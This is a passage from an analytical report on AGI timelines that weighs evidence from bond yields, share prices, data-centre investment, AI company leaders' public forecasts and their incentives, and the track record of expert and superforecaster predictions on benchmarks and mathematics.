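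Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They argue that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend more now would dominate. They also argue that growth above 30% a year could not happen without benefiting the whole economy, but this argument is less persuasive for growth of 11%.

Another objection is that few traders can afford to wait for yields to rise. Someone who thinks rates are too low can borrow long-dated inflation-linked bonds, sell them and buy them back more cheaply if yields rise. But if the 30-year real yield first fell from 2% to 1%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would become 34% more expensive. A fund that lost that much might have to close its position years before AGI arrived. And as with contracts on AGI, the winnings might be worth little to someone who is extremely rich or dead by then.

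These traders don't have to wait for AGI, though, because they profit as soon as enough other investors change their minds. The 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6% by the end of the year, which would have cut the price of such a bond by more than a third. A trader who had bet on AGI that March would have made a lot of money, even though ChatGPT did not come out until 30 November. The difficulty of holding the bet is also a weaker reason not to make it if a trader expects AGI soon, since someone who expects it in 2028 has to hold on for only about two years. This is one reason yields are better evidence against a widespread, confident belief that AGI will arrive very soon than against a belief that it will arrive in the 2040s.

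Investors may also not have thought about how AI will affect interest rates, though they had a strong incentive to do so. Chow and colleagues estimated that if bond prices were wrong about AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. Professionals have considered the question by now. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, published by the bond manager PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower rates in the medium term even if it raises growth later. Officials at the US central bank disagree about the direction. Christensen and Rudebusch report that one governor, Michael Barr, raised his long-run estimate of rates slightly because of higher productivity, while the chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

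But these discussions mostly concern an ordinary productivity boom, and bond prices may not fully reflect even that. US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7% before. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues from that episode that real rates are now lower than they would be if a similar boom were under way. Investors may therefore doubt that AI will have large economic effects at all, regardless of when they expect AGI.

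### What do share prices and investment show?

High valuations of AI companies look like a more direct sign that investors expect AGI, but they are harder to interpret than bond yields. In a simple model, a share is worth

D / (k − g)

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, g is the rate at which payments grow and k is the yearly return that investors require. If k is 8% and g is 4%, the share is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors come to expect 5% growth from this company alone, its value rises to about 33 times.

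Suppose investors expect the whole economy to grow one point faster as well. By the Ramsey rule, the required return also rises, by one point if θ is 1 and by two points if θ is 2. The share is then worth 25 times the payment, as before, if θ is 1, and 20 times if θ is 2. For this reason, Chow and colleagues conclude that AGI could raise or lower share prices even if it goes well, and that a growing fear of extinction would lower them. High prices for AI shares are clearer evidence that investors expect these companies to do better than the rest of the economy.

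Share prices are also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a smaller profit that comes sooner can be worth as much to investors as a larger one that comes later. At a required return of 8%, extra profits of $100 billion a year from 2030 are worth as much today as $147 billion a year from 2035. Neither stream requires AGI, since a company can earn a great deal from AI that writes code well but fails at much else.

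Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear the disruption AI could cause. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, reasons that technology shares would probably rise if AI caused huge disruption, so they partially insure him against losing his job. Such demand raises prices without anyone expecting higher profits. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a possible feedback between share prices and interest rates. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, wealthy households' saving keeps rates low, which helps to keep share prices high.

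Investment in data centres is stronger evidence that companies expect profits, because they lose the money if customers don't come. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and in June 2026 Wachter and Wachter estimated it at about $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify this spending. That would add about 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030, which is a lot for one technology but far less than growth of 20% a year would add.

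Wachter and Wachter's more dramatic scenarios add up to 58 points by 2030. These assume a 50% chance each year, for two years, of another productivity jump of the same size. They chose that assumption partly to match the AI industry's forecasts, so the scenarios don't independently support those forecasts. Interest rates might also reveal little about expected growth. In their model, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because people facing such an uncertain future also want to save more as a precaution.

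Sarma and colleagues are more positive about investment as a signal, since the companies are well informed and have their own money at stake. Investment most directly indicates how much computing power will be available. If the companies spend as planned, the growth in computing power behind the recent trends in AI abilities can continue through 2027, so a shortage of money is less likely to delay AGI before then. The spending plans do not show how much computing power AGI needs.

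## What do AI company leaders' dates tell us?

Most of the dates that AI company leaders give for AGI fall before 2030. These leaders have seen models that the public hasn't, but their predictions also help them raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments. Several of their shorter-range predictions can now be checked, and most of those were too early, by between five months and more than a year.

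### The latest dates

| Leader | Date of statement | Forecast | Milestone | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Within two to three years | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 25 November 2026 | 65% chance before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | More likely than not by the end of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Could come in one to two years | "Powerful AI" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
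| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 19 February 2026 | "May be only a couple of years away" | Early versions of "true superintelligence" | About February 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 | A system he will consider AGI | December 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "I think we're there" | AGI, in his own opinion | Already here |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | By March 2026 | By the end of 2026 | AGI | December 2026 |
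| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | "Now in sight" | Superintelligence | None given |

Hassabis told WSJ Magazine that human-level AI could arrive by 2028, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. "It's soon," he said, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." By human-level AI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what people can typically do, so he and Hassabis can give different dates without disagreeing.

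Amodei's date comes from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), as reported in Dagens' *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*. Altman made his February forecast in a speech in New Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reports that he also said more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). Musk's date comes from *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a critical scorecard by Intelligibberish. Zuckerberg's phrase comes from an open letter about Meta's plans.

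Only Legg's forecast includes a probability. Amodei and Altman described when something could happen, which may be much earlier than when they think it probably will. For example, the invented forecaster in the first section, who gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and had a median in 2030, could honestly say today that AGI "may be only a couple of years away". Amodei has also become less definite. Gizmodo reported that he said in January 2025 that "we will have" AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but a year later he said only that powerful AI could come that soon.

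### How the dates have moved

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AGI could still be five to 10 years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner. In his October forecast, the earliest date was about two years sooner than in the December range, and the latest date was about six years sooner. The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets report his earlier dates differently, so it is uncertain how his forecast changed in between.

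Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with AI agents. In April, however, he had listed other problems that researchers still needed to solve: AI does not keep learning from new experience, loses track of information in long tasks, and makes basic logical mistakes. Better agents may be a sign of progress on the last two, but an agent can become much more useful without learning anything permanently.

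Amodei's date has barely changed. The latest date in his January 2025 forecast was the end of 2027, and his January 2026 forecast moved it back by a month. In February he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". By September he seems to have been more surprised. In a video in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a* (2026), he says he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress.

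Musk has moved his date for AGI later. When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Less than two years later, his date was the end of 2026. People can learn very little about when AGI will come from a forecast that stays about a year away.

It is harder to say whether Altman has changed his mind, because he keeps changing the milestone. Early in 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Fortune (2025) reported that in September he said he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. In 2026 he talked about early superintelligence and about a system he himself would call AGI.

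### Has OpenAI already built AGI?

In March 2026, Altman told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," according to Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026). He later said he meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. In April, Brockman still spoke of AGI as something to come, saying in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI".

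TIME then published interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Altman expected to have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, and Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026) points out that Chen's figure is an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring it. Eight days after TIME published the interviews, Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. Information Age reported that AI experts disputed this.

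OpenAI's models improved a lot between March and September, but not in a way that explains these answers. The company has also defined AGI differently from its charter, for example as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" (The Next Web, 2026). In 2025 Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he commented that some people would apply it to any of OpenAI's five levels of progress, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Depending on the level chosen, AGI arrived with ChatGPT in 2022 or is still some way off.

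A lower bar for AGI also makes its arrival less important. Altman predicted in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence (Heath, The Verge). His 2026 dates, however, put superintelligence only about 14 months after AGI.

They also conflict with another of OpenAI's dates. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a month after Altman's "couple of years" to early superintelligence ends. A superintelligence would be far better than people at AI research, so the automated researcher should come first. Altman may mean something weaker by "early versions", or OpenAI may expect to reach its research goal early.

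### What happened to the AGI clause?

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the word "AGI" legal and financial consequences. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) explains that the "AGI clause" could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built a system that met the definition of AGI in its charter. Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, holds a stake worth $135 billion.

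OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the AGI clause in their contract in October 2025 and removed it in April 2026. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the October version let Microsoft keep important rights until 2032 and relied on an independent panel to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The current agreement has no panel, none of its terms depend on AGI, and OpenAI has no duty to say whether it has built AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

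Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered Altman's March 2026 claim by saying he did not think "we are anywhere close" to AGI, according to Aivora AI. The clause was still in force, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had feared OpenAI might trigger it. Nadella therefore had a financial reason to deny that AGI was near, although he may also have meant what he said.

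By September, Brockman could say without affecting the partnership that AGI had arrived. Siegler notes that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman pointed out that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. A declaration under the October 2025 agreement would have been much stronger evidence, because a panel would have had to confirm it.

### What leaders know

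Altman had already seen GPT-6 Astra at work when he spoke to TIME. Infobae describes a demonstration in which 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts and assembled a possible proof. His forecast of AGI by the end of the year therefore partly described a model that OpenAI was about to release. Outsiders could not have made the same forecast as confidently. Leaders also know how fast their unreleased models are improving. METR checked Anthropic in November and confirmed that progress there had sped up.

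The advantage leaders get from private knowledge is probably greatest over the next few months and shrinks quickly after that. A company knows about the models it is training and its plans for the next ones, which together may cover a year or so. To make a prediction about 2029, Hassabis has to extrapolate as outside forecasters do, though he has better data.

OpenAI's research goal for March 2028 is later than some outsiders' forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI's goal is also less demanding. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, but would not have to be better than the best human researchers. OpenAI kept this date after reaching its previous goal on time. Companies may prefer goals they can meet, but the date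 is still hard to reconcile with a belief inside OpenAI that superhuman research is only a year away.

A company's spending on chips can also indicate how confident its leader is in a date. In February, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was imminent. A company certain that powerful AI would arrive in 2027 would want as many chips as lenders would finance. But if it bought them and the AI came two years late, the payments could ruin it, so a cautious budget suggests that a leader thinks such a delay is quite possible.

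### What leaders gain from near dates

The most obvious incentive to predict early AGI is money, since investors will generally pay more for a company if they think it will have AGI in two years rather than 20. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Futurism remarked that this fitted the company's business proposition very well, since it needed much more money and computing power to build it. OpenAI has since been valued at $852 billion and, like Anthropic, has been preparing to sell shares to the public.

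Near dates also help companies recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI Under* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI's original pitch to researchers was "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical that it filtered out 99% of people and left talented, original thinkers.

Such a filter also selects people who expect AGI soon. Suppose that 10% of capable executives expect AGI within ten years, and that this belief makes someone 20 times as likely to lead an AI company. Then

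(0.10 × 20) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1) = 69%

of AI company leaders would expect AGI within ten years, even if none of them knew anything that other executives did not. Everyone in the example is sincere. Agreement among these leaders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and so is agreement among the staff they hire.

Some leaders want to influence governments. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. Amodei told Patel that he was sending a "message of urgency". In September, he called for a slowdown and said it could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" for safety research (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to*, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026)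 reports that Altman and Brockman now want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up.

A leader with this aim does not have to exaggerate. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years, governments should prepare for that possibility, and a leader may reasonably talk about it more than about the 80% chance that it won't. The public then hears mainly about the early end of the leader's range.

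These incentives all favour near dates, so a near date should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose a leader who privately expects AGI by 2029 would publicly predict it 90% of the time, and one who doesn't expect it would still predict it 60% of the time. A reader who gave AGI by 2029 a 30% chance, and who assumes the leader's private opinion is always right, should move to 39% after hearing the prediction. Since private opinions are often wrong, the change should be smaller.

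A large change of date is harder to explain this way. When Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025, he had the same commercial reasons to give an early date as he did ten months later. His wish to prompt governments to act may have grown since then, but the new date probably also reflects what he saw during 2026.

### Predictions that have come due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades one well-known prediction each from Amodei, Altman and Musk, and marks all three as missed. Because the site covers "the loudest public predictions about AI", its record probably makes leaders look worse than a random sample of their forecasts would.

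Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of" the code in three to six months, between June and September. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the LessWrong forum, concludes that he was probably wrong but that the true share may have been quite high. Nobody measures the share for all the world's software, and Intelligibberish complains that the claim was later narrowed to Anthropic. Even at Anthropic, the share may have stayed below 90% for a long time. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that Anthropic put the share written by its AI systems at more than 80%, and that its developers still had to check the code line by line. The prediction was too early for software in general, and perhaps a year too early for Anthropic.

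At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI could replace software engineers within a year, and half of all white-collar jobs within five years, according to Dagens. The deadline for the first prediction is next month. He said only that AI could replace the engineers, so people may well argue about whether the prediction came true even if most engineers still have jobs.

Also in January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". "Might" makes this almost impossible to disprove, but data from his own company suggest that he expected it too soon. OpenAI reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was still using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June 2026, agents at its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for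 each human workday, and the median researcher was using over $600 of agent computing a day. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman said on 1 December that models at the start of 2026 were not yet in mainstream use for building whole applications. On this evidence, his prediction came true at OpenAI about half a year late, and presumably later at most other companies.

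Musk's claim is the vaguest. In December 2024 he posted that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. If that means being better than everyone at every kind of thinking, AI had not done it by then and still has not. If outdoing every mathematician on a famous problem is enough, AI seems to have done it in September 2026, about nine months after his date, by solving a Millennium Prize problem. Around the same time as his post, he said it was "100%" certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

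OpenAI met its own deadline, but on a loose definition that it chose and applied itself. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had one. Fortune notes that the company used its own metrics. OpenAI's definition includes some tasks of a few days but sets no required success rate. In October its agents still failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so they must often fail at tasks that take a few days.

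Legg's forecast is still open. For more than a decade he has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and his new forecast for minimal AGI is somewhat more confident. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That milestone is much harder, but Legg's date looks far less eccentric now than it did then. If minimal AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would not count heavily against him, because he gave that outcome a 35% chance. The bigger problem is that people may not agree on whether it has arrived, since Brockman thinks OpenAI has already met a standard that sounds higher.

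Some less famous forecasts did better. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. By 2026 the leading models could do that easily. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

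### Does six months mean 18?

Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who assumed that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

| Prediction | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 3–6 months | Perhaps 17 months or more, even at Anthropic | About 3 or more |
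| Agents join the workforce (Altman) | Up to 12 months | About 17 months, at OpenAI | 1.4 |
| AI smarter than any human (Musk) | 12 months | 21 months if mathematics is enough; otherwise over 24 | 1.8, or over 2 |
| AI research intern (OpenAI) | 11 months | 11 months, by OpenAI's own measure | 1 |

Todd's rule fits the predictions about the intern and the agents. It fits Musk's prediction only if we read that prediction generously, because nobody knows how long the wait will be on the strict reading. Amodei's prediction about code barely fits, if it fits at all. The waits for code and agents would also be longer if the table covered the whole economy instead of the companies that build the AI.

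Todd's rule could mean that leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, or that they take up to three times as long as stated. Under either reading, something forecast to take six months could take up to 18. For dates several years away, the second reading allows much longer delays.

| Forecast | Latest date as stated | If up to a year late | If the wait is up to three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
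| Amodei, powerful AI | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2032 |
| Altman, early superintelligence | February 2028 | February 2029 | February 2032 |
| Hassabis, AGI | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2035 |

All four predictions had an expected wait of a year or less, so they cannot settle which version is better. Amodei's had the shortest expected wait but one of the longest delays, which is a slight reason to doubt that delays grow in proportion to the expected wait. But slow adoption may explain his delay, because the predictions about code and agents depended on how quickly people would start using AI at work, whereas the research intern only had to be able to do certain tasks. The leaders' dates for AGI are also about ability, so slow adoption should not delay them. However, OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as an intern, and Hassabis's AGI would have to learn continually,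 which AI still cannot do.

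## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Every forecast date for human-level AI that has already passed was too early. Since 2022, forecasts of narrower milestones have mostly been too late. AI did well on difficult tests and solved famous problems in mathematics years before most experts and skilled forecasters expected. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and economic growth have been more accurate. This record is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because most of the surprises have the same few causes.

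### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so this famous example is weaker evidence than Simon's.

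In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those 95 put it roughly 15 to 25 years away, the most common answer. Experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

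They had expected the predictions to be poor, because people learn to judge well when they get quick, clear feedback, and someone who predicts AGI may wait decades for any.

Simon's 20-year forecast fits the pattern of placing AGI about 20 years in the future. So do AI Impacts' last two surveys, which put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in December 2024. Most company leaders expect AGI in one to three years, so this pattern cannot explain their forecasts.

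Simon was certainly wrong, but a list of failed dates cannot show that forecasters as a group expect AGI too soon, because until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can be proven wrong. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2040, and that forecasters in 1990 named each year from 2000 to 2080 equally often. Their middle date would be exactly right. Yet by the end of 2026, a third of their dates would have passed, all of them too early, and nobody could yet show that any of the others was too late.

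### The 2022 tournament

Narrower milestones allow a fairer test, since a forecast can turn out to be too early or too late. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

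Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

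AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of the four tests an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, so both groups had expected much slower progress.

The forecasters overestimated progress in renewable hydrogen and carbon removal, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity still cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

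Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they generally tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right in this case. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

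Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

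### Panel forecasts since 2025

The institute's expert panel has since made more forecasts that can be checked, at least in part. Todd compared many of them with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
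| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current monthly rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%.

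A change to the test explains part of this miss. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others in June 2026. Scores then rose for every model, which suggests that models had lost points for some correct answers under the old answer key. The 40% and the 94% are therefore not quite comparable. But two models already public in June scored about 87% on the corrected problems, so the forecast date would still have been years too late.

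In August 2025 Todd, who sits on the panel, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. He says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake that may have been common. Near the top of the scale, the odds of solving a problem are a better measure than the score itself. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1.

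AI's score rose from 2% to about 40% in the year to December 2025. If it had kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would have reached about 70% by September 2026. If the odds of a correct answer had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached about 90%. The actual score was 94%, partly because the answer key had been corrected.

Experts appear to have underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, although the first score reported after their survey left room for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader commented that the score came from only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one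 of the 15, and three between them. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 58%, and the bottom of that range is close to what the experts had expected for 2026. Todd gives a later score of 53%, also for the end of 2025, which makes the forecast look clearly too low, even allowing for some luck.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts suggest that experts erred by assuming an older, slower rate of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the median expert's forecast. If it doubled every four months, the more recent rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey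 was still open.

Todd describes doing something similar, though panelists may have reached 3.4 hours in other ways. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and by the time he forecast the 80% horizon he had changed his approach. His estimate of six hours by the end of 2026 seems to be on track.

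Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The ranking varies by question. For example, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than experts did, and the trend so far supports their forecast. Todd also scored his own formal forecasts and found that three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

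### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
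| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

AI Digest's readers were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their forecast for FrontierMath is especially impressive. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025, eight months before Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was high for the expert panel. Some readers had an advantage because OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored about 24%, but the panelists knew about o3 too.

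AI Digest's readers were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In the survey, those who expected it later made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. The readers shared a close interest in AI, and knowing the recent scores may have helped them more than being right about when AGI will arrive.

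Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated most benchmark scores and badly underestimated revenue, the reverse of the mistake people usually warn about. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, where her forecast, made about a week before o3's score came out, was too low.

The most useful lesson may be that forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. AI Digest asked for predictions of scores one year ahead, while the panel's worst misses were forecasts for 2030. An error in the growth rate that makes a one-year forecast off by a few points can make a longer-term forecast off by several years.

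### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey rather than the roughly 29 years researchers had expected.

Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In November, Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

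The 2054 date was odd even when researchers gave it, because it came 12 years after their date for machines that beat people at every task. The gap was only three years in the previous survey.

The expert panel did better but still expected much slower progress than occurred. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year until a solution was found, this would imply about a 6% chance by September 2026. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

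Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this miss alone does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% by 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%. The result counts much more heavily against the second group.

People who follow AI closely also failed to predict it. Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about roughly four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is well beyond that standard, although a person worked on the proof with Claude.

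Todd thinks he went wrong by expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics. One of the main disagreements about AGI in 2027 is whether it is also small in AI research, where answers are often harder to check.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the pace it predicted. If AI took 16 months from publication to get as far as the scenario said it would in 12, the pace would be 12/16, or 75%. In August 2026 the group put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that pace, actual progress was two to five months behind the scenario.

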